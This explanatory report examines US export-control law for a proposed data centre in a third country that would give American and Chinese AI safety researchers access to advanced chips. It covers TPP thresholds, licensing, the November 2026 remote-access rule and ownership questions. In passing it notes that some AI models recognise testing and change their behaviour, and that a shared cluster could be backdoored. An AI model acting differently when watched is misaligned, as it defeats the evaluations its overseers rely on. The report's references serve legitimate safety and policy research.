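# Legal exposure of offering cloud compute to AI labs in rival states

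## What a third-country safety cluster is, and how export control law works

A third-country safety cluster is a data centre outside the United States and China that gives AI safety researchers from rival states remote access to computing power. These researchers study how advanced AI systems fail or cause harm, and how to prevent it. Nobody appears to have built such a cluster yet, but one would let teams from Boston, Beijing and Bangalore run experiments on the same machines and models and check one another's results. The operator, which would run the cluster and decide who may use it, might be a university, a foundation or an international organisation.

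Much AI safety research needs large numbers of specialised chips, and American companies design the best of them. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls, which require government permission to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad, to keep the most powerful chips from Chinese companies. Chinese teams therefore struggle to get the hardware, and American laboratories run legal and political risks if they share their own. Hosting a cluster in a neutral country such as Switzerland or Singapore seems to solve both problems.

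US officials may see the same arrangement as a way around the controls. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces the main export rules, issued a rule on remote access to chips. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using computing arrangements in third countries to escape existing restrictions. Most of a safety cluster's legal difficulty starts with this concern, because the cluster offers remote computing in a third country.

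### What the researchers would do there

Scientists from both sides already agree on much of the agenda. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev led the writing. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took part, along with staff of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and the Shanghai AI Lab. The first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), drew on a meeting with participants from 11 countries.

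Much of that agenda is evaluation, which means testing what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Some models now recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour, which makes the results unreliable. The 2026 contributors also want researchers to deliberately retrain openly released models for harmful purposes, to find out what a malicious user could get from them. That takes computing power for training as well as for running the model. They ask for secure evaluation infrastructure, ideally "double-blind", so that the tester cannot read the model's parameters and the developer cannot see which tests the tester runs. Their section on this infrastructure leaves open who should own it and where it should be located, and a neutral cluster would be one answer.

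Interpretability research tries to explain the calculations inside a model. It requires loading all of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, into memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so a team needs at least two such servers to run any experiment on a model of that size, and a good deal more for ambitious work.

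Verification is the third candidate, and perhaps the one that would benefit most from shared machines. It covers methods for checking claims about AI, such as a state's claim that it has kept to an agreement on what it trains. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a "Prover", who runs a computing cluster, and a "Verifier", who wants evidence that no undeclared job ran on it. It proposes a device that captures traffic at the cluster's network connections for the Verifier to examine later. Each side would want to test such a device by attacking it before trusting it, and a jointly used cluster would let them do so.

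*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) comes closer still to the idea of neutral computing power. One mechanism it describes is to re-run a sample of declared jobs in a data centre that both parties trust and compare the results. That data centre would need far stronger security than an academic cluster, because it would be used to police a treaty against states that might spend billions of dollars on cheating.

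### Who has proposed such a cluster

The nearest thing to a direct proposal for a third-country safety cluster is a single paragraph in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which suggests "building an international research cluster". The paper argues that some safety research needs more computing power than many academics have, so a partnership of states may have to build and maintain machines together. The partners could test verification tools by installing them on the cluster, and could share costs as the members of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, do.

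The same paper is cautious about a shared cluster. It assesses whether each field of cooperation could advance dangerous AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm. It finds verification research and shared protocols better suited to cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. Computing power is a difficult case because it has so many uses. A cluster that runs safety experiments can also train a harmful system, and a partner could plant a backdoor in the cluster. However, the paper notes that a shared system makes it easier for each party to see what the other is doing. That argument seems sound for jobs that stay on the cluster, but weaker for what researchers learn there and take home.

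Other proposals pool computing power for different purposes or among different members. Goldstein and Salib's *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) proposes that the two governments merge a leading laboratory from each country, fund the merged lab until it is the best in the world, and split the computing power for running its models roughly equally. The paper's goal is to end the race for the strongest AI, with safety as one benefit among several, and it does not discuss export control law. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) would pool machines among "bridge powers", countries other than the United States and China, to build frontier models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a cluster that the United States would share with its allies, and considers it unlikely that adversaries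 would be invited. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* would start with European states and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada.

Switzerland already supports a network that resembles a third-country safety cluster. The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) links research institutions to the Swiss national supercomputing centre, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence*. ICAIN shows that a neutral state can share computing power across borders. But its founding members are Swiss, Finnish, pan-European and African bodies (ETH Zurich, 2024), and it has not had to decide how to respond if a Chinese laboratory requests an account.

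Some experts would rather not share machines. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) argues that the US and China can reduce risks on parallel tracks, each for its own national security reasons, while they talk to each other about their safety practices. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, take a similar view of the government talks that began that year and would keep export controls off the agenda. The disagreement is about how much a shared machine adds. It may add little for evaluation methods, since teams can publish test code and run it on their own machines, but it adds more for verification, where both sides need to trust the same equipment.

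Research contacts between the United States and China have lasted despite political tension. In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), Yaqi Li counts twelve rounds of one dialogue between American and Chinese institutions since 2019, through a trade war and two changes of US president. Li credits the dialogue's survival to private funding and independence from diplomacy, and notes that Singapore has served as a venue both sides accept. A safety cluster could not rely on all of these conditions, because some chip shipments need a government's permission, which scholars do not need to publish a joint glossary.

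None of these proposals appears to explain in detail which export licences, sanctions checks and foreign laws would apply to a cluster open to both sides. The legal analysis behind *Building CERN for AI* concerns the institution's legal form. Anyone who wants to build a safety cluster therefore has to start from the general rules.

### How US law reaches a data centre abroad

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave them a permanent statutory basis. Before that, an earlier statute had lapsed and presidents had kept the regulations in force with emergency powers. Under the 2018 Act, the President controls the movement of items subject to US jurisdiction, whether an American or a foreigner moves them. The Act also covers certain activities of US persons anywhere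 in the world, mostly support for weapons programmes and foreign military intelligence. A US person is a US citizen, permanent resident or company, or anyone physically in the United States.

The Act exempts BIS from most of the steps that other US agencies must take before they issue a rule. BIS can therefore put a rule that affects a planned cluster into force on the day of publication and invite comments afterwards, as it did with the remote access rule on 19 November 2026.

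Whether the EAR apply depends mainly on the item and much less on the seller's nationality. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover everything in the United States and all items of US origin "wherever located". If a Dutch university sells used American servers to a university in Thailand, the EAR apply to the sale even though no American takes part.

Factories abroad make most chips. Nvidia, for example, designs its AI chips in the United States, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule brings such chips under US law. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant, or a major piece of equipment in a plant, that is itself a direct product of such technology or software. Advanced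 chip factories depend on American design software and manufacturing tools, so a chip can fall under the EAR even if it has never entered the United States.

The rule has several versions, each with its own list of technologies, products and destinations. The version for advanced computing now applies worldwide, and BIS kept that scope in November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). As a result, buying from a non-American supplier seldom takes an operator's chips out of US jurisdiction.

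Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign product such as a computer can stay outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up no more than 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for destinations such as Iran and Cuba. The rule does little to help a safety cluster, because the AI chips inside the computer usually fall under the EAR in their own right. The law firm Morrison Foerster also notes that reexporters cannot rely on the rule where the November 2026 remote access control applies.

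Being subject to the EAR does not by itself mean that anyone needs a licence. A rule in the Federal Register (2022) moved the foreign direct product provisions into the part of the EAR on scope to make this clearer. The EAR do not cover published information or the results of fundamental research, among other things, so much of what safety researchers write will fall outside them, though the hardware they use will not.

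### Export, reexport and in-country transfer

Three events can trigger a licence requirement for an item subject to the EAR. An export sends the item out of the United States. A reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, as when a server goes from Taiwan to Switzerland. An in-country transfer changes its user or its use within one foreign country.

An in-country transfer is the event an operator is most likely to overlook, because the hardware need not move. Suppose a Zurich institute buys a cluster for its own climate models and later hands half of it to another organisation in the same city. That half now has a new user. If the institute instead keeps the whole cluster but opens it to outside customers, the use has changed. A purchase that was lawful when made can thus lead to a licence requirement later, and the person who must apply may have had no part in the original sale.

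Under the EAR, showing someone technology or source code can count as exporting it. If an engineer in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same room, the conversation counts as an export to the colleague's country.

### Controls on destinations, users and uses

Whether an export, reexport or in-country transfer needs a licence depends first on the item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the code that determines which controls apply to it. Advanced AI chips are classified as 3A090, and computers that contain them as 4A090. BIS then restricts these items based on where they are going, who will receive them and how they will be used.

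A destination control depends on the country to which an item is exported. Advanced chips need a licence for export to Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to two other groups of countries. In November 2026 BIS extended this requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying recipients headquartered in the United States. Operators must therefore check licence requirements before placing advanced chips in Singapore, which hosts the most prominent scientific meetings on joint safety research. Switzerland is in none of these groups, so exports there don't need a licence on the basis of destination alone.

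An end-user control applies to particular recipients wherever they are. Since November 2023 BIS has required a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the company operates elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS restated this in May 2026 because companies had become unsure whether the requirement still applied. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Zurich therefore needs a licence for chips that a Swiss company can buy without one. Another end-user control is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive items subject to the EAR without a licence. Huawei is on it, so although its staff could contribute to the Singapore Consensus, the company could not,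 without a licence, receive the hardware to carry it out.

End-use controls apply based on how an item will be used. This matters for cloud computing because a laboratory in Shanghai that rents time on a Swiss cluster receives no chip, so a rule about who receives chips does not obviously apply to it. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for the chips when the person who sends or transfers them knows that they will serve a data centre providing significant computing power to restricted-headquarters users. Knowledge includes awareness that this is highly probable, which BIS can infer from warning signs that the person chose to ignore.

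A transaction has to pass all of these controls. The Zurich institute in the example may be in a permitted country and have no Chinese parent but still need a licence because of the customers it plans to serve.

### What a licence is

A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, with the items, quantity, recipient and purpose specified. Applications are filed electronically, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy can also review them. Licences usually carry conditions, and breaching a condition violates the EAR. The EAR also contain licence exceptions, which anyone who meets the stated terms can use without applying.

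BIS publishes how it will review each type of license application. Under a presumption of denial, BIS expects to refuse the license, and the applicant must show why its case is special. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh the facts of each application with no presumption either way. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of certain chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

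The conditions for exporting chips to China, as printed in the Federal Register (2026), cap total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume that goes to customers for use in the United States. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before export, and the recipient must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. So BIS is concerned with who uses the chips remotely even when it is willing to let them go to China. An operator that offers accounts to researchers from rival states should expect BIS to take the same interest in its users.

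### The questions an operator has to answer

The legal position of a safety cluster depends on seven questions. A favorable answer to one does not make up for an unfavorable answer to another, so no single permission covers the cluster.

1. Which law applies to the chips, given their classification, their route and the country where they will stand?
2. Does network access for a particular user require a licence, and does the answer change with the amount of computing power?
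3. What may the staff do? An American engineer in Geneva carries obligations that a Swiss colleague does not, and training or repair can count as controlled technical assistance.
4. Which rules cover model weights that a laboratory brings to the cluster, or that researchers produce there?
5. Who is the user? The operator needs to know about parent companies, government lists and sanctions, and sometimes about the data the user brings.
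6. What does the host country require under its own export control, data and security laws? Compliance with the EAR does not discharge duties under foreign law.
7. What does the user's home country allow? A Chinese laboratory may need approval from Beijing before it sends data or technology abroad, even if Washington and the host have no objection.

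## Buying and hosting the chips

Whether a supplier needs a US licence to deliver chips to a cloud operator depends on how powerful the chips are, which country they will be hosted in and who ultimately owns the operator. The supplier normally applies for the licence because it ships the chips, but it needs the operator's help to answer BIS's questions about ownership and use.

### How BIS rates a chip

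BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). A technical note to ECCN 3A090 gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and running a neural network consists mostly of these operations. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately in their datasheets. An operator can therefore multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length, which is the number of bits used to store each number. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Some datasheets also advertise a doubled speed for data that contains many zeros, but BIS ignores that figure.

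Nvidia rates the server version of the H100 at 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,800. The TPP is the same at 8 bits, because the chip performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long. The newer B200 reaches about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second in Nvidia's fastest liquid-cooled systems, a TPP of about 40,000, but only about 4,500 trillion in the standard eight-chip server, a TPP of about 36,000. An operator close to a legal threshold needs the figure for the exact product it is buying.

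Both chips are far above the export-control threshold. ECCN 3A090.a covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). It also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance per square millimetre is high enough. Buying older hardware does not help much, because even Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has a TPP of 4,992. A second paragraph, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker chips.

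Computers that contain these chips fall under 4A090, but the invoice may list a different code. A server with encryption functions may appear as 5A002.z or 5A992.z, where ".z" means the product contains a controlled AI chip. The operator should ask for the complete code, since 5A992 without the ".z" covers many ordinary commercial electronics.

BIS also uses TPP to decide when remote access to the machines needs a licence. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12,000,000 across the data centre.

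### Where the chips will stand

The licence requirement for destinations has changed twice in two years. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export the most powerful chips to any country, with exceptions for close allies. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026 and restored the earlier requirement, which covers Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns, and Group D:4 contains those that raise missile technology concerns, including several Gulf states.

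BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to these groups. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there are more likely to end up with someone who isn't allowed to have them. The list can grow quickly because the Secretary of Commerce can designate another country after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

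The exclusion for American recipients also covers foreign subsidiaries of American companies. It depends on reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Morrison Foerster explains that whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file these reports. An American operator in Singapore would therefore depend on its supplier to keep the exclusion valid.

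The licensing requirements for a cluster in Singapore depend largely on who runs it. If a Singaporean university is the operator, its supplier needs a licence for the first delivery and for every later expansion. Buying used servers that are already in Singapore does not avoid this requirement, because it also covers in-country transfers. If an American foundation or cloud company is the operator, the same machines can arrive without a destination licence, but the exclusion removes only that requirement, and the control on remote access still applies. American operation also creates a political problem, because Chinese researchers would be working on a cluster in American hands, and the attraction of Singapore was that neither side controlled it.

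The rules are simpler for Switzerland because the US has no destination-based licence requirement for it. A Swiss operator can order B200s without a US licence if it has no restricted headquarters or parent and its supplier has no knowledge of a prohibited use. The US rules do not cover any permits that Switzerland itself requires.

That advantage might not last. The AI Diffusion Rule would have covered Switzerland, and BIS could now add Switzerland to the list of five. BIS has also promised to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and has said the consequences could include import restrictions and new licence requirements. Serving Chinese laboratories with US approval is not evasion, but the Swiss government would still have reason to want the approvals documented before the first machine arrives, because any penalty could affect every other Swiss buyer of advanced chips.

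### Who owns the buyer

A buyer headquartered in a restricted country cannot avoid the licence requirement by choosing a permitted country for the chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) imposed this requirement from 17 November 2023. At first, a supplier needed a licence only if it had knowledge that the chips were going to a company with its headquarters or parent in a restricted country. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a Hong Kong parent counts too.

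The AI Diffusion Rule then moved the requirement for the most powerful chips from the section on end users into a new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, suppliers could not tell whether the older requirement still applied. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, without licences during the gap. Trump administration officials disputed whether there had been a gap.

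On 31 May 2026, BIS took the position in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the requirement still applied because it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS added that genuine data centre operators who otherwise comply with the EAR did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of the guidance, "until further notice". That is some comfort to an operator who bought used machines in good faith, though BIS can withdraw this assurance at any time.

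Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) points out that moving the requirement to a different section made it apply on a strict liability basis, so a supplier could break the law without knowing who owned its customer. The November 2026 rule amended that section again and may have removed strict liability, so the current text is worth checking. Suppliers will probably act as if strict liability still applies. Crowell & Moring (2026) advise exporters to trace each customer to its ultimate beneficial owners, wherever the customer operates.

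Suppose a Swiss foundation runs a cluster, and a university in Beijing pays a fifth of the costs and appoints two of the ten board members. The foundation has its headquarters in Switzerland and has no parent, so on the wording of the guidance its supplier needs no licence on this ground. The supplier will still want to know whether the university can direct the foundation and whether it receives computing time in return for its money, because providing that time could fall under the control on remote access.

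If a Beijing university owns 60 per cent of a Swiss operator, the operator is a restricted-headquarters buyer and every delivery of chips needs a licence. BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial. This applies even if the servers never leave Zurich and an American professor directs the research.

A company owned equally by a Chinese and an American university is the hard case, because the May 2026 guidance gives no percentage at which an owner becomes a parent. The guidance also refers to an ultimate parent "company", so a lawyer could argue that a university or a ministry does not qualify, but a supplier facing strict liability is unlikely to rely on that argument. The partners could ask BIS for an advisory opinion or avoid the question by leaving ownership to someone else. If someone else owned the company, Chinese institutions could still take part as users and scientific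 advisers, perhaps with a minority of board seats. That would make the purchase easier but give the Chinese side less control over a facility that both sides are supposed to trust.

### The conditions a licence can carry

The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China gives the best indication of what BIS wants in return for a licence. If the applicant meets the rule's conditions, BIS reviews exports from the United States to users in China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, is within both limits, while the B200 exceeds them.

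Several of these conditions concern remote users of the chips. BIS requires a list of the intended remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there. The applicant must also describe the physical security of the site and the recipient's customer checks, which have to keep out military users and listed organisations. A recipient that rents out computing power may not pass on model weights trained on the chips to any user not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

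The last condition would be the most awkward for a safety cluster. Research groups often form new partnerships, and a team that has retrained a model to study its failures will want colleagues elsewhere to examine it. The operator would need to know in advance who those colleagues are or go back to BIS for each addition. Listing remote users would be less of a burden, since the operator of a cluster with a few dozen approved projects knows its users much better than a commercial cloud provider does.

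The rule does not itself create a way to supply a third-country cluster, and its logic can seem perverse to a safety researcher. If a Beijing university orders H200s from the United States for its own campus, BIS reviews the application case by case. But if the university's Swiss subsidiary orders the same chips for a shared cluster in Zurich, BIS applies a presumption of denial, as it does to reexports to China from other countries. BIS kept these stricter policies when it relaxed the one for direct exports.

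### Approval in advance

Under the validated end-user (VEU) programme, BIS approves a recipient once, and suppliers can then ship to it without individual licences. BIS created a version for data centres in 2024 and rewrote it in January 2025. One approval would be very useful to an operator in Singapore that expects to expand its cluster every year. It would be of little use to an operator in Switzerland while shipments there need no destination licence.

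However, the conditions suit a commercial cloud company much better than a shared research facility. As of August 2026, BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* offered "universal" status to operators headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries. Other operators, including Singaporean ones, could apply for "national" status only if their government had an arrangement with Washington, which a university could not get on its own.

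An approved operator had to tell the US government about every joint activity with an organisation headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. It also had to report shareholdings from those places, except very small stakes in certain listed companies. It could have no ties to Chinese military users, and BIS counted research agreements as ties, which could exclude a cluster whose Chinese partner university also does defence work.

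The security requirements were also demanding. Data centres had to meet the US government's standards for its own high-risk cloud systems and undergo an annual outside audit. Server rooms could have no windows, and the site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. Anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or military needed an escort to enter the data centre. The escort rule need not stop Chinese researchers from using the machines remotely, but it would make the site hard to run with a mixed technical staff.

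It is unclear how much of this remains in force. The January 2025 version was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS withdrew in November 2026. The withdrawal removed the ECCN for model weights, on which several of the conditions depended, and BIS also amended the part of the EAR that contains the guidelines. An operator should ask BIS whether the programme is taking applications, and under which conditions, before relying on it. Even if the programme has lapsed, the old conditions probably show what officials would want from a large cluster with Chinese partners.

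### Chinese chips

An operator that avoids American chips by buying Huawei's Ascend processors, the best-known Chinese alternative, may still violate US export controls. On 13 May 2025 BIS told industry that using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models, risks violating those controls, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The possible penalties include fines, imprisonment and the loss of export privileges.

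The warning covers Chinese chips because BIS is applying the foreign direct product rule, which brings a foreign-made chip under the EAR if its manufacture relied on certain US technology. BIS thinks Huawei's chips probably did rely on it, and that someone probably broke the EAR by making or delivering them without a licence. General Prohibition Ten then forbids anyone to buy, use, store or service an item subject to the EAR knowing that a violation has occurred. The published warning makes it much harder for a buyer to plead ignorance.

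The argument holds only if a given chip is the product of US technology, and an operator could in principle show that it is not. But only Huawei and its manufacturer have the evidence, and a neutral foundation would struggle to get it. The risk also extends to researchers, because an American scientist who runs experiments on an Ascend cluster is using the chips. An American university's lawyers would probably tell its staff to stay away, and without American researchers the two sides would no longer be working together on the cluster.

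BIS does not appear to have withdrawn the warning. It also does not appear to have published a penalty against a foreign operator for using Ascend chips, so nobody knows how a contested case would end. The warning covered particular models, and Huawei has since released newer ones, but the same reasoning applies to any chip made with US tools. The VEU guidelines also required operators to end any dependence on advanced chips from Chinese producers, so a cluster that mixed Ascend and US chips could not have qualified.

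Buying chips from a designer in a third country is only a limited way around US export controls. Almost every such designer relies on an outside factory, and factories that use US technology must presume that an advanced chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. In November 2026 BIS reduced the ways to overcome that presumption for designers in countries that need a licence, a group that now includes Singapore.

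## Renting out computing power to users from restricted countries

Until November 2026, US export law largely let the operator of chips lawfully in Zurich or Singapore choose who could use them over the network, because BIS treated renting out computing power as a service and not as an export. Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to restricted-headquarters users, meaning users that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A small safety cluster can stay below the limit, but the operator of a medium-sized one may struggle to tell whether it has crossed it, because several of the rule's key terms have more than one plausible meaning.

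### Computing power as a service

BIS (2009) concluded that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The EAR control the movement of items, and a rented machine stays where it is. BIS gave this view in an advisory opinion, a letter that applies the regulations to the facts an enquirer describes. The enquirer had asked about companies that let customers store data and run programs on remote machines.

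BIS set limits on this reasoning that still matter to operators. A provider that sends controlled software to a user is exporting it, though publicly available login programs do not count. Manuals, instructions or consulting that teach a user how to operate the machines are also subject to the EAR unless they are publicly available, so an operator would benefit from publishing its user guide.

US persons need a licence if they know their work will directly assist missile projects in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. In the same opinion, BIS confirmed that renting out computing power can count as such assistance, even though the service itself is outside the EAR. It added that, to serve some customers, providers might need a separate licence from the Treasury, which administers US sanctions.

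The licence terms under which a computer was exported can also restrict who uses it. In 2009 one licence exception let exporters ship computers on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, even over a network. The condition still applied if the new owner rented the machine out. BIS made an allowance for systems that spread work over so many machines that nobody could tell who was using which. An operator should not rely on that allowance today, because scheduling software records which job ran on which chip, and BIS now asks for lists of remote users in some licence applications.

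Two of the answers favored providers. A provider did not become the exporter of a customer's results just because the customer took them abroad, and it did not have to ask about anyone's nationality.

BIS applied the same logic to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). Letting foreign customers run a program on an American server without downloading it is not an export of software, though it may still transfer technology to them. DeButts (2014), a lawyer who summarised the opinions, counted this as the third in a series, after the 2009 letter and a 2011 opinion on cloud computing and releases of technology to foreign nationals.

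Cloud companies built their compliance systems on this position for nearly two decades, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Under this position, after October 2022, a laboratory in Shanghai could rent a thousand H100s in a third country, although it could not buy one without a US licence that BIS would probably refuse. Critics called this the "cloud loophole". Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes it as a perceived gap in BIS's authority that helped a bill on remote access pass the House of Representatives.

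According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the November rule materially narrows the old position but does not overturn it. BIS still listed its 2009 and 2011 opinion letters on its website in August 2026. An operator that stays under the new limit can therefore still treat remote access as a service, provided it respects the older restrictions on software, technology and weapons work.

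### What the new rule covers

The rule added § 744.24 to the EAR. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers an advanced chip within a foreign country now needs a licence if they have knowledge that the chip will be used in a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, summed over all the chips that count, to or for restricted-headquarters users.

Throughout the rule, BIS writes "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where it would previously have written "Artificial Intelligence". A footnote explains that the change follows Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. "Advanced SI semiconductors" are the same H100s and B200s that earlier rules covered. "Super Intelligence" does not refer to machines that outperform humans, so an operator cannot escape the rule by showing that its models have modest capabilities.

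The vague passages are harder to interpret because of the rule's unusual drafting history. According to BIS's press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president, ordered the rule and drafted it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan that they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS will still have to answer the public's questions and decide licence applications, but its officials may not always know what the drafters meant.

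Morrison Foerster lists the covered items as chips under ECCN 3A090, computers under 4A090, servers whose codes end in ".z", and related software and technology. The control excludes high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that manufacturers place beside an AI chip, when it is sold on its own. The control applies worldwide, so it covers a data centre in Switzerland or Germany as well as one in Malaysia. It would not cover a cluster of ordinary processors.

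A supplier needs a licence if it knows of the prohibited use at the time of the transaction. BIS increasingly stresses that awareness of a high probability of such use counts as knowledge, and Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) calls this the most important trend in enforcement. This is a particular difficulty for a safety cluster founded so that American and Chinese researchers can work together. A commercial cloud company might plausibly tell its chip supplier that it doesn't yet know who its customers will be, but the cluster's charter already states that its users will include Chinese researchers.

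The charter can also help, because the supplier's knowledge has to include the amount of computing power as well as the identity of the users. If the charter caps what users headquartered in restricted countries may receive at, say, 10,000,000 TPP, and the scheduling software enforces the cap, the supplier has good evidence that the chips will not serve the prohibited use. Without a cap, a careful supplier would probably assume that they will and apply for a licence.

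The rule covers direct and indirect access, and computing power provided "to or for" a restricted-headquarters user. Access is direct if a Beijing university has accounts on the cluster and runs its own jobs, and indirect if a company in Dubai rents part of the cluster and lets a Shenzhen firm use it. "For" also seems to cover work that someone else does on the user's behalf. If a Chinese developer hands a model to the operator, whose own staff test it and send back a report, the operator has arguably provided computing power for the developer, even though nobody from China logged in.

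That reading would cover the double-blind evaluations that many safety researchers want. A neutral operator that runs everything itself might think it avoids the export rules, but under the words "to or for" it probably doesn't.

**Customer checks.** BIS expects data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in a D:5 country or Macau. This expectation is broader than the licence requirement. For example, a French start-up with a 15 per cent Chinese shareholder does not have a Chinese parent, so the computing power it uses should not count towards the limit, but the operator still has to find out about the shareholder. In 2009, providers did not have to ask where a customer came from.

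The *de minimis* exemption for foreign products with few American parts does not apply if anyone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision because it covers a US chip even after a foreign manufacturer has built it into another product.

A Beijing university that wants to use a thousand H100s in Zurich has a better chance of approval if a Swiss foundation rents them to it than if its own Swiss subsidiary tries to buy them. BIS will decide rental applications case by case, but it presumes denial for such purchases. For a safety cluster, this is a strong reason to have a neutral body own the chips and bring Chinese institutions in as users.

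BIS has not had time to show what it will ask for in return. In February 2026, before the rule came out, Morgan Lewis suggested that the conditions for chip sales to China might be a guide to later controls. Those conditions include a list of remote users, so an operator could prepare by keeping a register of users and projects that it would be willing to show officials.

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos each person sees. BIS exempted them because it believes they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption lets Chinese-owned shopping and video services keep running their recommendations on rented chips abroad. It does little for researchers, since a recommender system used to study how recommendations affect teenagers, for example,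 is hardly commercial.

### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit allows roughly 757 of them, or 94 of the usual eight-chip servers. It allows about 333 B200s in standard servers, and about 2,400 of the older A100s. The operator can therefore offer fewer of the newer chips before it needs a licence, and replacing H100s one for one with B200s more than doubles a cluster's aggregate TPP.

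Much safety research needs computing power well below this limit. An interpretability experiment may require holding a model with a trillion weights in memory, which two H100 servers can do while using about 2 per cent of the limit. Retraining an openly released model to see how easily someone could remove its safeguards also usually takes a small fraction of the limit. Training a model from scratch is possible on a modest scale. If 757 H100s ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed for 100 days, they would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly eight times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

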